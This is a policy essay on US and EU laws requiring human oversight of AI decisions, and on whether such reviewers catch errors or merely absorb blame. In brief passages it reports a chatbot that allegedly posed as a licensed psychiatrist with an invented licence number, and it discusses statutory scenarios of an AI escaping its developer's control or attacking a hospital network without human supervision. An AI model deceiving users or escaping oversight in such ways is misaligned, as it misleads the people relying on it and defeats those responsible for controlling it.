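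The bill passed the Senate 37–0. Industry groups led by TechNet objected mainly to its incident-reporting section, which McNerney removed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). Cost remained a problem. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) estimated that compliance might cost agencies together tens of millions of dollars a year. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to need six full-time employees and $4.6 million in the first year.

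According to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), an Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, and it died when the session ended that month. The cost may well have been the reason, since almost nobody opposed the idea.

Oklahoma's HB 1916 from 2025 was much broader, covering both public bodies and private companies. Its high-risk category included AI in health care, law enforcement, financial services and critical infrastructure. The text in AGORA's *Oklahoma Responsible Deployment of AI Systems Act* (2025) required "qualified overseers" to validate AI outputs before they took effect, but it defined a qualified overseer only as a "trained individual" with authority to override the system. The bill set no requirements for what the training should cover, so a bank could have qualified an employee by showing them a one-hour video.

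The bill never became law. In 2026 Representative Cody Maynard tried a narrower bill, HB 3545, on human oversight and public disclosure when state agencies use AI. It passed the House but stalled in the Senate, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* reported. Oklahoma did enact a law that reserves some decisions to teachers, who must review anything AI produces before using it in class. The law also bars schools from using AI as the main basis for grades.

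### What a licence adds

A licensed profession already has a standard and a body to enforce it, so the legislature doesn't have to invent either. A medical board deciding whether a doctor competently reviewed a stroke patient's file can consult clinical guidelines, past cases and other doctors, whereas a court judging the property manager's heating agent has no comparable sources.

A licence also gives the reviewer something to lose. An insurance clerk who accepts bad recommendations may get a warning from a manager, who may also want the files cleared quickly. A doctor who does the same can lose the right to practise anywhere in the state, which makes it easier to refuse an unreasonable instruction. If the reviewing doctor's name and number are on the denial, the doctor who requested the treatment can call to dispute it. Malpractice insurers also have a reason to ask how doctors use AI,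 because they pay for the mistakes.

Regulators can often use licensing law before anyone proves an injury. Manatt Health reports that in May 2026 Pennsylvania took action against Character Technologies under the state's medical practice law. One of the company's chatbots had allegedly presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist and given an invented licence number.

This case is strong for medicine, where the institutions are old and well funded. It is much weaker for a recruiter, a landlord or Oklahoma's "trained individual", who has no licensing board. A legislature can require such people to be qualified, but it would then have to define the qualification and pay someone to check it.

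Even in medicine, the professional doesn't control the workplace. A medical board can discipline the insurer's doctor but usually not the manager who set the doctor's quota. Everyone else may also blame the doctor, because the law made the decision the doctor's alone. California's legislature tried to deal with this in AB 2575, which passed both houses in 2026. According to CalMatters, the bill would stop a developer or hospital from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden its software. It would also protect health workers who override AI from retaliation, according to the union National Nurses United.

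### How many minutes the reviewer has

A clinician can't exercise independent judgment without time to read the file. Suppose an insurer's software recommends 2,100 denials a day. Each reviewing doctor costs the insurer $1,200 a day and has 420 working minutes after breaks and meetings. The number of minutes for each case is 420 divided by the doctor's daily quota.

| Daily quota per doctor | Minutes per case | Doctors needed | Cost per case |
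|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 12 | 60 | $34 |
| 70 | 6 | 30 | $17 |
| 210 | 2 | 10 | $6 |
| 420 | 1 | 5 | $3 |

These figures are hypothetical, but ProPublica and others have reported on algorithms that deny requests quickly with little review by physicians, according to PYMNTS.

A doctor might be able to read the treating doctor's letter, the recent notes and the insurer's criteria in twelve minutes, but clearly not in one. An insurer with five doctors could still claim that a licensed physician decided every case, and the licence would make the claim sound more convincing than it should. SB 1120 would give a regulator grounds to object, because it requires the doctor to consider the patient's history, but the regulator would need to check how long the doctor had each file open.

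The table also shows that proper review is affordable when the stakes are high. Three weeks in a rehabilitation clinic cost thousands of dollars, so $34 for a careful decision is reasonable. But the insurer saves $31 per case, or about $66,000 a day in total, by choosing the fastest review over the slowest, which is a strong temptation if nobody measures how long reviews take.

Deadlines add to the pressure. If the insurer employs 50 doctors and gives them twelve minutes per case, they can finish 1,750 cases a day, which leaves 350 unfinished. After 25 working days the backlog is 8,750 cases, or five days' work, and the insurer begins to miss California's ordinary deadline. It can hire ten more doctors, hurry the ones it has, or approve more requests without a doctor's review. SB 1120 makes the last option easy, which is good for most patients but may raise premiums.

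A legislature could help by requiring insurers to record review times and report them with their denial rates. Maryland's insurers already have to report each quarter how many adverse decisions they made and whether they used AI, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). The state's insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase in adverse decisions. Adding the median review time to these reports would cost little, and an insurer would have difficulty justifying a median of forty seconds.

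### Decisions too fast for anyone to approve

More staff won't solve the problem when a system acts every few seconds. California's transport department has tested AI that adjusts traffic signals to current conditions. If such a system controlled 500 signals and changed each one's timing 40 times an hour, it would make 20,000 changes an hour. A person who spent five seconds on each could approve 720 an hour, so the department would need 28 people working without a break, and none of them would have time to look at the traffic.

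Under SB 833, the department would presumably have judged prior approval disruptive and switched to periodic review. Oklahoma's HB 1916 had no such exception. A bank that used AI to block stolen cards, for instance, might have had to wait for an overseer's approval while the thief kept using the card.

It would be better to have a qualified person approve the limits within which the system acts. A traffic engineer could set a minimum crossing time for pedestrians that the software can't shorten, and rule out green lights in conflicting directions. In June 2026 the company UpDoc announced federal clearance for a medical AI product that already works in a similar way, adjusting patients' medication doses within limits set by their clinician. The clinician still makes a decision that requires a licence, but only once instead of at every dose.

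Utah is piloting a different approach, in which AI renews certain routine prescriptions and doctors check its work less as it builds a record. For the first 250 patients, doctors review renewals before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000, they review them afterwards, and then they check only a monthly sample of 5–10%. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board demanded the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that only licensed practitioners should oversee refills. State officials refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal in advance. Missouri's clause on final authority would probably have ruled out the later stages.

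Whether 250 patients are enough depends on how rare the dangerous mistakes are. If the software makes a serious mistake for one patient in 500, the chance that it makes none in the first 250 patients is (1 − 1/500)^250, or about 61%. Across all 1,250 patients in the first two stages, the chance falls to about 8%. If the reviewing doctors catch every mistake, the state would therefore probably find the problem before it moved to sampling, but quite possibly only after a patient had received the wrong prescription.

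## The case against new oversight duties

Some scholars think that people who watch AI systems usually don't catch enough mistakes to justify the cost of oversight duties, and that these duties give the public false assurance. Business groups argue that existing law already deals with the harm, so a new duty mainly adds expense and uncertainty.

### Three kinds of policy and why they may fail

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, court rulings, manuals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep the discretion to depart from the software's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

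Green argues that none of these policies reliably protects anyone. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial government uses, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision. They also give agencies an incentive to add someone who just clicks to approve. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, but Green reads the research as showing that they often follow bad advice and override good advice.

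Policies that ask for meaningful human involvement expect reviewers to be free to disagree with the system, to understand it and to weigh all the relevant information. But officials in most high-stakes settings are already free to disagree. Explanations of how a system works can make people trust its wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system's output.

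A more basic objection is that agencies often buy software because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. The argument is convincing for forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, because nobody can look up the answer. It is much less convincing for the warehouse applicant in Denver, whose reviewer only had to read the dates on a CV.

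### How a weak check can make a bad system look safe

If human review doesn't work, a rule that requires it may waste money and also lead officials to accept software they would otherwise have rejected.

A hypothetical state benefits agency accuses 40 innocent people of fraud in a typical month. A vendor offers software that will find far more fraud but will also flag 300 innocent people a month. The agency's director would normally refuse, but state law allows the software as long as a caseworker reviews every flag, so the director buys it. The caseworkers clear 60 of the 300. The review helps those 60 people, but the agency now accuses 240 innocent people a month instead of 40.

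This result depends on what the director would have done without the rule. If the agency would have bought the software anyway, the review spares 60 people and makes nobody worse off. Green shows that officials and courts cite human oversight when they defend doubtful systems. That makes the argument plausible, but it doesn't prove that they would have rejected those systems without human oversight to cite.

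One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision. The court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Judges had to keep their discretion and receive a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

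Green finds this reasoning circular, because a tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The criticism is a little harsh, since a score could change the outcome of a close case without deciding it alone. But the court was worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, and a list of warnings does not make a score more accurate.

Some European and British guidance suggests that people who agree with the software too often aren't really making the decisions. Green replies that an agency should improve or stop using software it trusts only because staff will frequently overrule it.

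### Operators who take the blame

Human review also gives an organisation someone to blame. Green recounts how police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the people who had used the system. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed it or decided to use it.

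Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. Yet the accident began with a clogged pipe that had been causing problems for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

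Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the public heard far more about their mistakes than about the control room or the managers. Similarly, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver at the wheel eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

A few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. However, Crootof, Kaminski and Price report in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that American judges regularly hold the human operator, rather than the people who designed or deployed the robot, liable for accidents involving robots.

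A badly drafted oversight duty could make this worse. Under the Missouri bills' broad definition of an owner, a junior employee who monitored the heating agent at night might have owed the same duty as the company that built it.

### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Crootof and colleagues think part of the trouble is that lawmakers rarely specify what the human is supposed to do. They describe a mistake called the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers make this mistake when they add a person because software handles unusual cases badly and people handle them well, without considering how the person and the software affect each other. People who work with the software may stop looking for information themselves, and their skills can fade.

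They identify nine jobs that a lawmaker might have in mind, which would look like this at the benefits agency:

| Role | What the caseworker would be there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and cases that the general rules don't fit |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give claimants reasons for a decision |
| Dignitary | Make sure that claimants deal with a human being |
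| Accountability | Answer for the result |
| Stand-in | Show that the agency has done something about the risks of AI |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that software might replace |
| Interface | Help claimants use the system |

A caseworker who is supposed to correct mistakes needs the authority to change a decision. One who is supposed to explain decisions needs to know how the software reached them, but doesn't need the power to reverse them. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs neither. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins.

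The jobs can also conflict. A compulsory interview might protect claimants' dignity but make decisions slower and less accurate. A legislature could reasonably accept that tradeoff, as long as it didn't also promise fewer errors. If a statute doesn't specify the caseworker's job, nobody can tell whether the caseworker is doing it well.

### What these critics want instead

Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify any use of an algorithm in high-stakes decisions before it starts, rather than simply removing the human. An agency would first check whether the use was acceptable at all, because better oversight can't fix a use that violates people's rights.

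The agency would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the software. Checking whether a claimant's income exceeds a limit needs little discretion, so well-tested software could do most of it. Deciding whether a claimant who misreported income meant to deceive the agency needs much more. Humans should make that decision, and they should use software to help only if it is reliable and research shows that it improves their decisions.

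Where people would work with software, researchers would test the two together. They could begin with laboratory studies of ordinary volunteers, which are quick, and then repeat the test with real caseworkers. The agency could adopt the software only if it improved decisions and the caseworkers could do the checking expected of them. It would then have to keep monitoring the caseworkers, for example for racial disparities in their overrides of the software.

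Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

These rules would probably have stopped the benefits agency from buying its software, because a trial would have shown that caseworkers caught only one false flag in five. The proposal is harder to apply to private companies. An insurer has no city council to approve its plans, although a regulator could demand the same test results.

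Crootof and colleagues take no position on whether any particular decision should involve a human. If lawmakers require one, they should state the human's role and then regulate the software, the worker and the workplace together. The crashes of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show why. Boeing initially blamed the pilots, but investigators found that the automated flight controls had a design flaw and that the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about them.

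US railway rules are one of their models. Designers of certain train control systems must give the operator timely feedback on what the automation is doing and why, and use no more than seven colours in displays. Nuclear regulators have 563 pages of guidelines on how control rooms should present information.

A regulator seems unlikely to write 563 pages on an AI agent that manages heating. Railways and nuclear plants have specialised regulators and a limited range of equipment, while property managers and recruiters use many different products. Crootof and colleagues accept that such heavy regulation may be less justified where lives are not at stake. But a legislature could follow their advice to specify the human's job with almost no effort.

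### Whether better conditions would help

Supporters of oversight can reply that people often fail because they lack something they need. The operators at Three Mile Island had no reliable reading of the water level, and the triage nurse lacked both time and authority. Their failures don't show that better-equipped people would also fail.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk effectively. The caseworker would need:

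- **Causal power:** the ability to stop a false accusation, not just comment on it.
- **Epistemic access:** enough knowledge to recognise a doubtful flag and know what to do about it.
- **Self-control:** the ability to stay attentive and act on a decision, which exhaustion or a very dull job can undermine.
- **Fitting intentions:** a real wish to prevent false accusations, without a stronger incentive to do something else.

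According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. This fits with Elish's argument. An agency can't fairly hold its caseworkers responsible for an error if it denies them the power or information to prevent it.

Many US states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind the algorithm says its score doesn't replace the doctor's judgment, but a doctor who ignores a high-risk score may face prosecution for overprescribing, as Crootof and colleagues point out. A duty to justify every override in writing might make caseworkers more careful, or it might similarly teach them that agreeing with the software is safer.

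Sterz and colleagues call the evidence on human oversight mixed, a more optimistic reading than Green's. In one promising method, the software produces a set of possible answers that will contain the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, that answer is used. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people and software are more accurate this way.

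Companies may also be able to reduce automation bias by changing the product design and working conditions that Laux and Ruschemeier identify as its causes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on work design, adds that a motivating job could make overseers more likely to have good intentions. Approving nearly identical flags for eight hours is probably not very motivating.

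The reply is logically sound, but it doesn't show that an oversight duty will work. The four conditions come close to defining success, because someone who can prevent a harm, sees it coming, stays in control and wants to prevent it usually will. The value of a duty depends on how often real workplaces meet these conditions, and at what cost. Sterz and colleagues don't settle how effective oversight must be in a given setting. They also recommend training and explanations, which Green thinks have already fallen short.

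The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Green considers it an open question how well human oversight can work at best, and sees promise in asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer. But Green would presume that an agency's oversight doesn't work until the agency has evidence that it does. That seems the better presumption when a mistake could take away someone's income, since any agency can claim that its staff are careful.

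### The argument that existing law is enough

The other argument against new duties is that existing liability, discrimination and consumer protection laws have no general exception for AI. This argument holds whether or not human overseers do their job well. After the burst pipe, the family downstairs can already sue the property manager for negligence, and perhaps the software company for a defective product. An employer that unlawfully discriminates against women is liable whether a manager or a computer program rejected them, and a company that misleads customers about its software may break consumer protection law.

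They also let companies choose the precaution that works best. The property manager could prevent a flood with an employee, an automatic minimum temperature or a better agent. A statute that requires an employee might lead to a more expensive and less reliable safeguard.

The Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* uses this argument against Ohio's HB 469, citing the state's existing consumer protection, negligence and data privacy laws. The center is an advocacy group that favours light regulation. Its critique mostly defends the interests of start-ups, investors and blockchain developers, although the center presents itself as a voice for consumers. Like NetChoice in Missouri, it also objects to the liability the bill would place on people who use AI.

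The group expects compliance costs to favour large companies, and arithmetic supports this. If training and record-keeping cost $20,000 a year, that is $2 per decision for a company that makes 10,000 decisions a year and $400 per decision for one that makes 50. The group also warns that developers might collect more user data to prove that they control their systems. This is possible, but much of the useful evidence would concern the system and its overseers. To prove that the alarm worked, the property manager would need temperature records and a note of who responded, not more information about the tenants.

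The US Chamber of Commerce made a more detailed case against Colorado's August draft rules. The Chamber represents the interests of more than three million businesses, many of which would have to pay for compliance. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) said in *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that small businesses might abandon AI tools or leave the Colorado market. The comment focused more on overlap with existing federal rules than on negligence law.

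Lending is the clearest example. Federal law already requires lenders to explain credit refusals and lets people dispute errors in their credit reports. Crenshaw wanted lenders that followed the federal notice rules to count as compliant with Colorado's disclosure rules. That is sensible, because two letters with slightly different explanations would help nobody. But Crenshaw also proposed excluding credit underwriting tools already under comprehensive federal oversight. This would also remove Colorado's right to human review, and the federal notice rules don't require a person to reconsider the refusal.

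Some of the other objections were weaker. Crenshaw described the act as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, which leaves out three of its five conditions. The complaint that small businesses might not have an independent reviewer was fair in principle, but the draft required one only where feasible. Crenshaw's objection to the ban on AI assistance was stronger, because the ban could make reviews slow and expensive for a company with thousands of adverse decisions. A company could test whether such assistance improves the reviews or just adds another source of bias.

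### What existing law leaves out

Existing law helps the family with the ruined furniture much more than the warehouse applicant. Negligence law usually doesn't compensate people for purely financial losses such as a missed job, and discrimination law helps only if the rejection was connected to a protected trait such as race or sex. An applicant rejected by a program that misreads everyone's dates equally badly may have no claim under either. The argument that existing law is enough is therefore stronger against the Ohio and Missouri bills, at least for physical damage, than against Colorado's act.

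Even the family could struggle to win a lawsuit, because existing law doesn't settle in advance who should have watched the heating agent. The family would also have to prove what happened inside a system it had never seen, using records that the defendants hold. Crootof and colleagues note that algorithmic failures can be hard to identify and assess afterwards. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that gaps in negligence and product liability law, including contract terms that limit liability, distance AI companies from the harm and make victims less likely to be compensated. It proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it.

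Crenshaw objected that the detailed review records in Colorado's August draft could expose companies to unnecessary litigation. But people who have to rely on lawsuits need this kind of evidence. Anyone who argues that lawsuits make Colorado's rules unnecessary, which Crenshaw did not, will therefore find it hard to oppose the records too.

These gaps don't justify every new duty. A requirement of "proper oversight" would still leave the family arguing about which owner should have installed the alarm. A law that named the responsible company and required it to keep records would help them much more.

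### More regulation or less

These two arguments support opposite policies, so a legislator can't simply combine them. Green would stop an agency from using software until the agency had shown that people could oversee it. The Chamber objected to much lighter rules, which let a company start using the software immediately and review a decision only if someone complains.

Relying on existing law could also recreate the problem of token overseers. A company that fears a negligence suit may employ someone to watch its software, because this looks careful and costs less than redesigning the product. If the software then causes an accident, that employee is an obvious person to blame. Crootof and colleagues argue that the law already helps create moral crumple zones in this way, so repealing an oversight duty would not necessarily remove them.

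Green and Crenshaw partly agree about routine decisions. Green would let trustworthy software make most decisions that need little discretion, and Crenshaw wanted Colorado to treat simple eligibility checks as generally outside its act. They differ on who should have to produce the evidence. Green's proposal would require the benefits agency to test its software and its caseworkers before it accused anyone, whereas a system that relies on lawsuits would require people who had already lost their benefits to find a lawyer and prove what went wrong.

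## Whether the scope of a duty can be drawn

To comply with an oversight duty, owners have to know which of their systems it covers. No scope threshold that drafters have tried cleanly separates dangerous systems from harmless ones.

### The Missouri phrase, word by word

The first printed version of Missouri's House Bill 1746 worded the duty very broadly, requiring owners to oversee any AI system whose outputs "could reasonably be expected to impact human welfare, property, or public safety".

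"Could" sets no minimum probability, so it covers rare effects that "is likely to" would have excluded. "Reasonably" is the only word in the phrase that narrows the duty much, because it rules out far-fetched effects.

The bill doesn't say how large an "impact" must be or whether it must be harmful. Under a literal reading, a film recommendation that cheers somebody up has an impact on human welfare. The bill doesn't define "welfare" either, which might mean only physical safety or might also include income, education and mood. It sets no minimum value for "property", so a four-dollar refund qualifies. "Public safety" is a more familiar idea, but the three terms are joined by "or", so a system needs to affect only one of them.

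The definition of AI is just as broad. It covers software that can simulate human-like cognitive functions, such as problem solving, and produces outputs through data-driven algorithms, "rules-based logic" or other computational methods. A tax program that applies fixed rules could qualify without any machine learning, because it solves a problem that many people find hard. Its answer also affects their money. A small landlord could easily own a dozen such systems, including an accounting package, an email filter and the route planner on a caretaker's phone.

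A court might well read the phrase more narrowly. Judges often interpret a vague word by the words around it, so "welfare" beside "property" and "public safety" could mean health and livelihood. The bill's next sentence refers to "foreseeable risks", which suggests that the drafters had only bad effects in mind. This narrower reading is probably right, but owners would have had to wait for a judge to set a limit that the legislature could have set by writing "seriously harm" instead of "impact".

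### Why a vague phrase might be good enough

Supporters of the bill reasonably answer that the clause has little practical effect until somebody gets hurt. The original text created no inspector and no fine for poor oversight. A landlord who never thinks about the email filter might technically be in breach, but nobody would have a reason to sue.

If a landlord's email filter hides a tenant's message about a gas leak, a broad duty is useful because the landlord can't argue that the law doesn't cover email filters. For a spell-checker, "proper" oversight might mean no more than rereading the letter.

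Negligence law already limits the duty to guard against trivial risks. In *Lopez v. Three Rivers Electric Cooperative* (2000), a case about a helicopter that hit power lines, the Missouri Supreme Court linked the duty of care to a likelihood of harm serious enough that ordinary people would take precautions. Like Learned Hand's formula, that test combines probability with severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone calls for precautions, but the same chance of misspelling a name usually doesn't. If judges read the Missouri clause the same way, it won't cover most of the absurd examples.

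Foreseeability also limits what a careless owner has to pay for. In the case of the heating agent, the property manager could foresee burst pipes and would have to pay for the ruined furniture. If the family moved to a hotel for the night and got food poisoning there, the manager probably wouldn't owe them anything for it, because food poisoning isn't one of the risks that make it careless to leave an apartment unheated.

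However, companies have to make decisions before anyone sues. An insurer or a large customer may want written confirmation that a company complies with the law, and the company's lawyer can't give it without knowing which systems the law covers.

The Missouri Senate's committee substitute would have made this problem worse. It kept the phrase about impact but required owners to document their oversight, so an owner could breach the duty before any accident. It also let a court or the attorney general require risk assessments, where the original bill hadn't specified who could. The substitute's narrower definition of AI helps, but unclear scope matters more when the owners covered have to keep records.

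### Systems with many uses

The heating agent does one job, so its owner can imagine how it might fail. This is harder with an AI assistant that answers any question. The property manager might pay for one to write letters to tenants, but a caretaker could ask it how to remove mould, and it could recommend mixing two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas.

Whether the manager could have foreseen the caretaker's poisoning depends on how generally a court describes the harm. Anyone could foresee that the assistant would sometimes give bad advice, but hardly anyone would foresee that advice from a letter-writing tool would poison the caretaker. Courts have always had to choose how generally to describe a harm, but the choice seldom changes the result for a product with one purpose. For a general assistant, the choice can decide the case, because a broad enough description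 makes almost any harm foreseeable.

Scope is also hard to draw because some owners use a system far more than others. Suppose one answer in 10 million leads to a serious injury. The manager's staff ask 2,000 questions a year, so the manager should expect one injury every 5,000 years. The developer answers 100 million questions a day and should expect ten injuries a day. The original Missouri bill treats both as owners of the same system. Its scope clause depends on what the system's outputs could do, not on who uses it or how much, so taken literally it covers both owners or neither.

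Ordinary negligence law handles this better because a court considers what each defendant could foresee from its own position. A drafter could borrow that approach by limiting the duty to harm owners could foresee from their own use of the system or from supplying it to others.

### Lists of uses

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on a list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The list has eight headings, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and the courts. A separate rule covers AI in products such as medical devices, if an outside body has to assess the product before sale.

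A company that makes CV-ranking software can find "recruitment" on the list in a few minutes, which is a large advantage over the Missouri phrase. But every list has gaps. Annex III includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not of car or home insurance. It doesn't mention software that helps a private landlord choose tenants, which would be high-risk only if it did something else on the list, such as assessing creditworthiness. It lists the supply of heating as critical infrastructure, but the legislators almost certainly didn't mean an agent that controls the radiators in one building. The Commission can add uses later, but probably only after someone has noticed the problem.

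The Act also defines AI more narrowly than Missouri does. According to its preamble, the definition excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A program that checks doses against a table compiled by pharmacists would therefore be outside the Act, even though a mistake in the table could kill a patient.

Lists also take in minor tools that happen to be used in serious fields. Article 6(3) lets a provider remove a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of the following:

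- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by job number
- improves something that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a rejection letter
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result (for example, it might show that a recruiter has become stricter since March)
- prepares for a human assessment, for example by translating CVs

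A system that profiles people can't use this exemption, so a CV ranker stays in the high-risk category. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before it sells the product and give them to a regulator on request.

The exemption could miss the kind of mistake that led to the warehouse applicant's rejection in Denver. A tool that only copies dates from CVs into a table might qualify as a narrow procedural task. Colorado's act similarly leaves out tools used solely to organise or present information for human review. If a recruiter rejected everyone whose row showed less than twelve months' experience, the exempt tool would have caused the whole problem. A regulator could answer that such a tool does pose a significant risk, but a provider may not think that of a simple date reader.

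### Influence on a decision

Colorado's act covers a system if its output is more than a "de minimis" (negligible) factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, complained that this threshold is much lower than California's. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), by the law firm Seyfarth, called the meaning of "materially influences" the most important unresolved issue in the August draft.

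The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible tests and invited the public to choose between them.

| | Trivial-influence test | Substantial-factor test |
|---|---|---|
| An output doesn't count if | Its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental | It was not a substantial factor |
| If other factors mattered more | The output can still count | The output may not count, if independent factors played a significantly larger role |
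| Evidence that helps the employer | The recruiter recorded a decision before seeing the score, never saw it, decided against it, or applied a fixed cut-off such as a minimum grade | The recruiter examined substantial other information that supports the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide |

The difference between the two tests matters most for careful employers. A recruiter might see a score of 38, then read the CV for ten minutes and reject the applicant for lacking a forklift licence. Under the trivial-influence test, the act might well apply, because the score may have affected how the recruiter read the CV. Under the substantial-factor test, the employer has a good argument that the missing licence mattered far more. If the recruiter had looked only at the score, the act would apply under either test.

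Under both tests, the state presumes material influence if the software ranks, scores or classifies a person, the decision-maker looks at the result or uses it to screen information, and the outcome is consistent with that result. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) therefore advised employers to expect any tool that ranks or scores people to be covered, whichever test the state chose.

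The state picked the substantial-factor test for its October draft, and the US Chamber of Commerce approved. But Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, correctly objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer can independently reach the same conclusion as the software. If the software recommends rejecting 80% of applicants and the recruiter's decisions are unrelated to its recommendations, those recommendations will still match about 80% of the recruiter's rejections.

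Crenshaw also argued that the presumption removes the incentive to have people review decisions. This is less convincing, because an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that somebody had done a proper review. The presumption makes the employer produce the evidence, which a rejected applicant could not do because only the employer knows what the recruiter read.

The state kept a presumption in the rules it adopted in November. According to Staney, the presumption applies when the employer reviews a score or ranking before or during the decision. To rebut it, the employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had and whether they could disagree.

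The scope of an influence test depends on which decisions it applies to. The Colorado General Assembly limited its act to seven areas and excluded activities relating to fraud prevention technology. The benefits agency that bought the fraud-detection software might claim that exclusion, although a decision to stop someone's benefits is plainly the kind the act was written to cover.

### Size of the harm

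California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses two much larger numbers, which a developer can check without a lawyer. The law makes the biggest AI developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

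A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

1. Give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
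3. Escape the control of its developer or user.

Here human oversight is part of the definition of the danger, and the law doesn't directly require anyone to provide it. If an AI agent attacks a hospital network by itself and 60 patients die, the second item applies. If a criminal directs every step of the same attack, it doesn't. This makes some sense, because the item is aimed at AI systems that act alone. The difficult case is a criminal who starts the agent and checks on it once an hour. The committee's analysis lists no definition of "meaningful", so a developer could argue that this counts as supervision and omit such attacks from its risk assessments.

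The harm threshold excludes much serious harm. An error in dosing software that kills one patient in each of 200 hospitals over a year probably does not count as a single incident. An accident that injures 50 people is also excluded, because the minimum is 51. A smaller company can train a dangerous model without having the main duties, though the $100 million revenue threshold in an earlier version of the bill would have covered more companies. The computing threshold will also need review, so from January 2027 California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

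SB 53 covers very little that is harmless, apart from powerful models that never come close to causing a catastrophe. Its scope is a sensible way to choose which AI developers to watch, but it would be useless for deciding whether a property manager should supervise an AI agent that controls heating.

### Five systems under four tests

The table below shows the differences using ordinary products. The spell-checker is in an office, the satnav is in a private car, and the CV ranker scores job applicants. The dose checker warns hospital staff about dangerous prescriptions. The chatbot belongs to an online shop and can grant or refuse refunds.

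| System | Missouri, original bill | Missouri, committee substitute | Colorado's act | EU high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | Arguably covered: a wrong word in a medical letter could hurt someone | Probably not: it seldom influences real decisions | No: the act excludes spell-checking by name | No: not a listed use |
| Satnav | Yes: a bad route can endanger people | Probably | No: it makes no consequential decision | No: it guides a driver but doesn't manage road traffic |
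| CV ranker | Yes, if "welfare" includes work | Yes | Usually, because of the presumption | Yes: recruitment is on the list, and profiling rules out the exemption |
| Dose checker | Yes | Yes if it learns from data; less clear if it uses a fixed table | Generally no: hospitals under the federal health privacy law and federally regulated medical devices are exempt | Yes if it is AI in a medical device that needs outside assessment; no if it only applies rules that people wrote |
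| Refund chatbot | Yes: a refund is property | Probably, if it decides by itself | No: shop refunds are not a covered subject | No, though it must disclose that it is AI |

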